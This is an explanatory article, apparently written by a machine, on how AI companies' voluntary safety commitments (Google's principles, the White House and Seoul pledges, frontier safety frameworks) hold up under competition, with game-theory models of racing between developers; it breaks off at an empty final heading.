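# Corporate responsible AI commitments under competitive pressure

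## The kinds of promises AI companies make

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish ethics principles, sign pledges with governments, and write policies on how they will handle a model that turns out to be dangerous. These public promises are largely voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required the companies to make them. The same companies compete for customers, investors, staff and government contracts, and keeping a promise can take time or money that rivals do not spend.

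In September 2023, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet its own safety standards (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, rivals with weaker protections would set the pace. Even without that general commitment, it delayed its next model by six weeks in November 2026 to strengthen safeguards against hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

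Frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable AI models of the day, make three kinds of promises: responsible AI principles, pledges to governments, and frontier safety frameworks. These companies include Anthropic; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, with its research arm Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon have signed many of the same pledges.

### Responsible AI principles

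Responsible AI principles are a company's general statement of values for its AI work, such as fairness, safety and accountability. Google published a well-known set in 2018. Its seven objectives are that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available for uses that fit the other principles. Google also named four kinds of application it would not pursue: weapons, technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google called these principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development."

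The objectives left Google a great deal of discretion, because it would proceed where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. The exclusions were closer to rules, though the one on overall harm also depended on weighing benefits against risks. The weapons exclusion covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, so a general-purpose tool that an army also uses could fall outside it. Google stated in the same text that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

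### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to:

1. test models through red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks;
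2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
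7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments covered less than the list suggests. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could release a new model as powerful as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without those commitments applying. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model (Wang, Huang et al., 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

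The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, but nobody took on checking them in the meantime. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that there was still no monitoring mechanism.

The second major pledge came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to a new set of commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as non-US companies such as Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more specific than the White House list. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework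 before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set out the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, how the company would keep risks below that point, and what it would do if it could not, which "in the extreme" meant not developing or deploying the model at all.

That promise is strong, but companies chose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they could change their approach later as long as they published their reasons.

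Governments still collect such pledges. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

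### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework, both within months, according to Anthropic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic.

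The underlying logic is "if-then": if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place. In practice this takes four steps, and Anthropic's handling of biological weapons risk illustrates each of them.

The company first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

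It then tests each model for that ability, which has proved harder than companies assumed in their early frameworks. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It also supported a lengthy trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

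Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from a model. Anthropic calls its safeguards for this threshold ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3"). They include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, limits on who can be exempted from that screening, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and it applied the stricter safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold.

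The last step is deciding whether training or release should go ahead. Anthropic's 2023 policy was supposed to settle this with a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. Under the current policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. The company publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the report also needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

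The table compares the main examples of each kind of promise.

| Promise | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who checks it | How precise it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles (2018) | Google | Google | No outside checker named | Broad values, with a few firmer exclusions |
| White House commitments (2023) | The White House published the text and the companies agreed to it | No set procedure; the White House changed the scope for later signatories | No monitoring body | A few concrete actions, such as bug bounties, among general aims |
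| Seoul commitments (2024) | Two governments announced the text and the companies agreed to it | Each company can change its approach if it publishes its reasons | Companies report on themselves | Clear on what a framework must contain; companies set the thresholds |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, 2026) | Anthropic | The board, in consultation with the Trust | Mostly Anthropic; an outside reviewer checks procedures about once a year | Detailed thresholds and procedures; looser on safeguards for future models |

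None of these texts gives an outside body the power to stop a release. Even the yearly review of Anthropic's policy covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgements about risk were sound. Anthropic must obtain a fuller outside review of a Risk Report only if either the Trust asks for one, or the report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to assess the risk.

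### Four ways a promise can fail

People who accuse an AI company of breaking its word may mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs too.

A promise can be so vague that no conduct would clearly break it. The White House signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which a company could claim to have done by hiring one person. When Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance, they found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own.

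A company may make a clear promise and not keep it. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This evidence is second-hand, and the three may have complied later.

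Anthropic's lapses were much smaller and better documented. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could learn of the delay only because the policy set a deadline and Anthropic chose to publish the result, so a company with a looser policy or less candour would have looked better. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work.

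Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is the most prominent example of a different category, in which a company rewrites a promise to allow conduct the old text ruled out. Informed readers disagree about whether this rewrite was a retreat or a correction. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first, then concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice, though they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The change is also in some tension with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. However, those commitments let companies revise their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did.

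Finally, a company can follow the procedures it promised and publish the documents on time, but make the same decisions it would have made without them. The old version of Anthropic's policy created a temptation of this kind, Williams and Freund explain, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Their analysis contains no evidence that Anthropic gave in to the temptation, but an outsider would have had trouble telling. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like." It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. The company also considered, and rejected, defining its future safeguards so that they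 would be easy to meet.

Rewriting is the easiest of these failures to spot, at least when a company keeps old versions of its promises online. Loss of effect is the hardest, because showing it requires knowing what the company would have done without the promise, and usually only insiders can say.

### Timeline

- 2018: Google publishes its AI principles.
- July 2023: Seven companies agree to the White House commitments; eight more join in September.
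- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect, with a pause commitment.
- November 2023: Four developers agree at Bletchley to testing before release.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments.
- July 2024: Apple signs the White House commitments.
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic issues version 2.0 of its policy and discloses its lapses under the first.
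- May 2025: Anthropic switches on its ASL-3 safeguards.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0, without the pause commitment.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government testing before release.
- 8 July 2026: Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy takes effect.
- 1 August 2026: The White House meets its deadline for a framework for voluntary model reviews, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.
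- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces a six-week delay to its next model, which it may extend in January.
- 2 December 2026: Anthropic updates its policy page, which still lists version 3.4 as the latest.

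## Why companies adopt public commitments

Companies make voluntary promises for five main reasons: a public controversy, the threat of regulation, the need to recruit and keep staff, demands from customers, and imitation of a rival. Usually several of these apply at once, and the companies' announcements can obscure them. Google published its 2018 principles without mentioning the military contract that had set off months of protest among its staff. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after a lawsuit over a teenager's death, and did not mention the lawsuit. Much of the evidence about motives therefore comes from a promise's timing and how closely it matches what critics had asked for.

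### Project Maven and Google's principles

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were collecting more video than human analysts could watch. The project used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage. In March 2018, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* revealed that Google was supplying some of the technology. Many Google employees had learned of it only the week before, from an internal mailing list, and some were outraged. Google responded that its software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". It added that it was already developing policies on military uses of machine learning.

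The New York Times reported that by April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to leave the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning by mid-May.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, described the decision as an attempt to head off a rebellion. Pichai published the AI principles six days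 after Greene's announcement.

The protest clearly influenced the promise, since employees had asked for a written policy and received one within about two months. Google might eventually have published principles even without the protest. It had been assembling a patchwork of policies on these questions for years, according to *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, an Associated Press story carried by CBS News. The protest probably had the most effect on the timing and the decision to exclude weapons.

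Google's employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google excluded only technologies whose main purpose or use was to injure people. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Google did not make clear which weapons this meant or specify the "internationally accepted norms" that would limit its surveillance work. It was also unclear whether the exclusion covered Maven. Google had called the project non-offensive, yet it expected to talk with the Pentagon about how to finish the contract without violating its principles.

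The employees had also asked for enforcement, but Pichai did not specify how Google's commitments would be enforced. Bergen reported for Bloomberg that Google's cloud business could still pursue other military contracts. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge.

### Child-safety promises after lawsuits

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. A second lawsuit followed in December, over alleged abuse of an 11-year-old and a 17-year-old. Character.AI released new safety features the same month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), and CBS News reported that teenagers would have a different experience from adults.

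OpenAI did something similar a year later. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* (Belanger, 2025) reports that OpenAI published a post the same day promising to do better at helping people in crisis. On 2 September it promised parental controls within a month, and it launched them by the end of September.

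The controls let parents link their account to their child's, turn off features such as memory, and be notified if the system detected "acute distress". In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it had begun building family features earlier that year. If so, the lawsuit may have sped up an existing plan rather than prompted a new one. The main gap was that the controls did little for teenagers whose parents had not linked an account. OpenAI also conceded no fault, and in November it denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death, saying the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

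Character.AI went further in October 2025, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day, lower the limit over time, and introduce age checks. This is also the clearest case of a company responding to the threat of regulation, because Character.AI cited questions from regulators as a reason. The US Federal Trade Commission was then examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affected children. Futurism noted that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits.

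In *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, Nolan (2025) quotes a statement from Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, who called the ban a "good first step". She objected that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy while doing so, and that it had not addressed the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on its characters. The design features that encouraged this dependence remained in place for adults.

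OpenAI faced more lawsuits in 2026. Seven families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued in April, and the state of Florida sued in June. In August the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The protections apply automatically to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18, so they no longer depend on a parent. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users or imply that it has feelings. It also suggests a break to teenagers who have been active for 90 minutes within three hours, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

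Some gaps remain. Safety alerts still go only to parents with linked accounts, and OpenAI accepts that its automated systems can make mistakes (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*). OpenAI publishes its own test results for under-18s but did not commit to having outsiders check them. Legal pressure also continued after the launch, with eight more states suing in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

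At both companies, the measures became stricter as the lawsuits accumulated. Google's employees had no comparable way to keep up the pressure once the company had published its principles. A lawsuit can also end in damages or a court order, so the two companies being sued risked more than bad publicity.

### The "race to the top"

Companies make promises in response to controversy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that good practice can also spread without a scandal, because it helps a company compete. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

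Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

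Amodei does not claim that this always prevails, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also acknowledges a tension in his strategy, because a company has the most influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei is well placed to observe this mechanism, but he has an interest in believing in it, and he does not name the practices or the companies that copied them. Other evidence shows that staff and customers can influence a company's behavior, but not reliably.

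Employee protests led Google to back off Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, in 2018, but failed to stop another Pentagon deal in 2026. That spring, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later around a thousand, signed a letter opposing the deal, but Google went ahead. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports several explanations from current and former employees. Layoffs had weakened their bargaining position, and after Maven the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms.

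OpenAI's Pentagon deal, earlier in 2026, is the best example of pressure from customers. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's position before signing its own deal. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Employees were also protesting, and at least one senior person resigned, so it is impossible to say how much the boycott achieved alone.

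This episode partly supports Amodei. Anthropic's refusal gave the public a standard for judging OpenAI, and OpenAI moved some way towards it. However, the refusal did not stop Google from signing soon afterwards. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's terms appeared more permissive than OpenAI's, and the deal attracted less attention.

### How safety frameworks spread

Frontier safety frameworks are a better test of the "race to the top" because many companies have published one, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has tracked how many.

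By the Seoul summit in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published the first safety framework, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until early 2025 to publish frameworks, and four more companies signed later. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements* counted 12 companies with frameworks, nine more than at the summit about ten months earlier. The total was still 12 in METR's December 2025 update and in Williams and Freund's March 2026 count.

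The later group included Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Some of them did only the minimum or fell short of it. xAI had signed at Seoul, but its entry in METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, was only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded in February 2025 that most of the original signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise.

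When METR compiled its list, six signatories had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

These dates suggest that government pressure explains the timing of the frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. Two companies copied Anthropic in the eight months before they had a deadline, and nine more followed after making governments a promise with a set date. Imitation does explain much of what the frameworks contain, since many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, as Williams and Freund note.

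Upcoming laws may also have encouraged them. The European Union's AI Act was already a concern for American companies in November 2024, when Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, questioned whether their voluntary measures would satisfy it. But regulation alone does not explain the first two copies particularly well. Those came from Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which recruit from much the same pool of researchers, so Amodei's mechanism should be strongest for them.

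Neither explanation easily accounts for the six companies that published nothing, since they had made the same promise to the same governments and could read the same examples. Five of them are based outside the United States and may depend less on American recruits and customers, but Naver and G42, which did publish, are also based outside the country.

Other practices have spread more slowly, or it is less clear how they spread. A month after Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, Williams and Freund found that no other frontier AI company was giving structured explanations of its decisions to go ahead, though a month gave the others little time to adopt the practice. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Six companies signed a White House accord that September calling for similar steps across the industry,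 so if this practice spreads, a government will again have been involved.

Companies responding to the same pressure can appear to be imitating each other, as happened with child safety in autumn 2025. Within about two months, OpenAI launched parental controls, Character.AI announced its ban for under-18s, and Meta announced that parents would be able to block their children from chatting with its AI characters. Character.AI said it hoped to set a precedent, but all three companies had reason to act whatever the others did. OpenAI and Character.AI were facing lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and Meta was being criticized over internal guidelines that, according to Reuters, had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

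Copying can also lower standards, as Williams and Freund feared would happen after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. But Anthropic also added a provision that could raise them. It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost.

### Self-regulation as a way to forestall law

A more cynical explanation is that companies adopt voluntary rules to avoid binding ones. A company can cite its own safety policy as an argument against a new law, and it can change that policy much more easily than it could change a statute.

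The main evidence comes from people who have worked in the industry. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta's responsible AI team, told a US Senate committee in autumn 2024 that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth". Harris had helped California legislators draft several AI bills, and he described technology companies working behind the scenes to weaken or kill bills they disliked. He advised lawmakers to be sceptical of chief executives who say they want regulation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the same committee she had learned there "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

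The White House commitments fit this explanation in some ways. In November 2024, Miller asked the original seven signatories what they had done to keep their promises, and six described measures such as safety tests, bug bounties and watermarks. Biden administration officials were happy with the progress. The United States still had no law specifically regulating AI, and none of the companies mentioned an audit in their updates.

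None of this shows that the commitments prevented a law. Harris's testimony is evidence that companies lobbied against bills, which they could have done without making promises. Congress might have failed to act anyway, as it had on privacy, a failure Miller blames on partisan divisions. Stronger evidence would show that legislators dropped or softened a bill because they believed the voluntary commitments were enough.

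The history of safety frameworks also counts against the simplest version of the argument. According to Williams and Freund, these voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for advanced models. A subtler version is still plausible, because companies that write the first draft may end up with milder laws than legislators would have written from scratch.

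Motives probably differ between companies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in late 2024 that mandatory safety tests would soon be necessary, and in November 2026 he proposed legislation that would require audits and limit how fast companies develop frontier AI. That does not look like an attempt to avoid regulation. Still, Williams and Freund argued in March 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than it should have by its own reasoning. If the company could not risk pausing alone, they wrote, it should have been pushing harder for rules that would bind everyone.

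## How competition makes it costly to hold back alone

Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause commitment describes a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain if they all held back, but any company that holds back alone loses. Researchers have studied this kind of problem in AI with simple mathematical models. They reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what companies stand to gain and how much companies can see of each other's progress.

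### Two games between two companies

Suppose two companies are each about to release a powerful model. Each can hold back until it finishes its safety work, or rush. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for a company.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company rushes** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, rushing earns the company 4 instead of 3. If the rival rushes, rushing earns it 1 instead of 0. Rushing earns the company 1 more whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

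A penalty for rushing can solve a prisoner's dilemma, but trust does not, because even a company that is certain its rival will hold back does better by rushing. If rushing costs a company 1.5 in fines or lost business, it earns 2.5 by rushing and 3 by holding back when the rival holds back. When the rival rushes, it earns minus 0.5 by rushing and 0 by holding back. Only a penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice in both cases.

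Now suppose a company that rushes alone is likely to have an accident that damages its own business. Rushing alone is then worth only 3, and holding back together is worth 4.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company rushes** | 3 | 1 |

The best choice now depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is above one half.

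This game is a stag hunt, so trust can lead both companies to hold back. Each should do so if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If an outside inspection raises a company's confidence in its rival from 40% to 60%, the company should switch from rushing to holding back, even though the payoffs haven't changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection would help only if someone used the results to punish the company that rushed. Penalties also help in the stag hunt, because they reduce the trust a company needs. A penalty of 0.5 for rushing lowers the threshold from 50% to 25%.

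People disagree about which game theory model fits the competition between AI companies and between countries. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper counters that racing may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race too.

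### The "race to the precipice"

Real companies can also choose how careful to be, rather than simply whether to rush. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their race works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
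3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions always reduce a team's chance of winning.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

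The maximum capability, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, skill mostly determines who wins the race, so a team gains little by taking risks.

The simplest case has two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. However, the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε, so the expected loss is ε/2. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain and loss are equal, which happens at *s* = µ/(2*e*). If µ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

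The table gives the general formulas, along with results for µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 67% | 42% | 83% |

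The formulas apply when µ is fairly small. Once µ reaches *en*, teams that know nothing choose total safety, which explains the 0%. The 42% includes an extra term, (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*], that applies when µ is larger than *e*.

Less hostility always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. For example, if µ is 4 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

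Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level according to its lead over the team in second place, so it can take precautions when it is far ahead but cuts them when a rival is close behind. When hostility between teams is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

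Nobody has measured µ or *e* for the AI industry, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes would help, such as mergers, shared goals, or technical approaches that offer little reward for taking risks.

### What changes when companies can respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

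If that risk is low, the firms always race in the stable outcomes that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because each earns more when both race than when both keep to the pace of safety research. The firms would then have no collective action problem, and only outsiders would want them to slow down. The firms in their model care only about their own lost profits, so a risk that is low for them could still be unacceptable to the public.

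At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, much as in the stag hunt. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would prefer to pace together. At high levels of risk, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not.

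The low cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the high one is (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh also reached a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If a firm can hide a new model for a while before deploying it, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate risk, pacing can then survive only if the delay is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge is dangerous because teams can use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Openness helps when firms can also use it to catch and punish a rival that speeds up.

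*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the winner gains such a large advantage that no player is willing to come second. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have more reason to be careful, because their competition has no end point and they keep earning profits as long as they avoid disaster.

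### Conditions that help companies cooperate

If the payoffs matter this much, changing them may be a better strategy than appealing to companies' consciences. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Each condition corresponds to a number in the stag hunt above:

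- **High trust:** each company thinks the other is likely to hold back (a high *p*).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both hold back (the 4).
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it holds back alone (the 0).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by rushing alone (the 3).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both rush (the 1).

Improving any of these lowers the trust a company needs or increases the trust it has. If rewards from customers raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5, a company would need to be only one-third confident that its rival would also hold back, rather than one-half.

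Askell and colleagues expected close competition to make cooperation harder, because a company that is nearly level with a rival has more to gain from rushing, and the rival knows this. One possible remedy they cited was OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

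They advised correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. They also pointed to other industries that had tried to regulate themselves. The American nuclear industry's body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions, so it doesn't have to rely on trust alone.

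Askell and colleagues acknowledged that they simplified the problem. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. A company may also neglect safety unintentionally. But modeling competition as a one-off game probably makes the problem look worse than it is, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheating.

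### Where the models fit poorly

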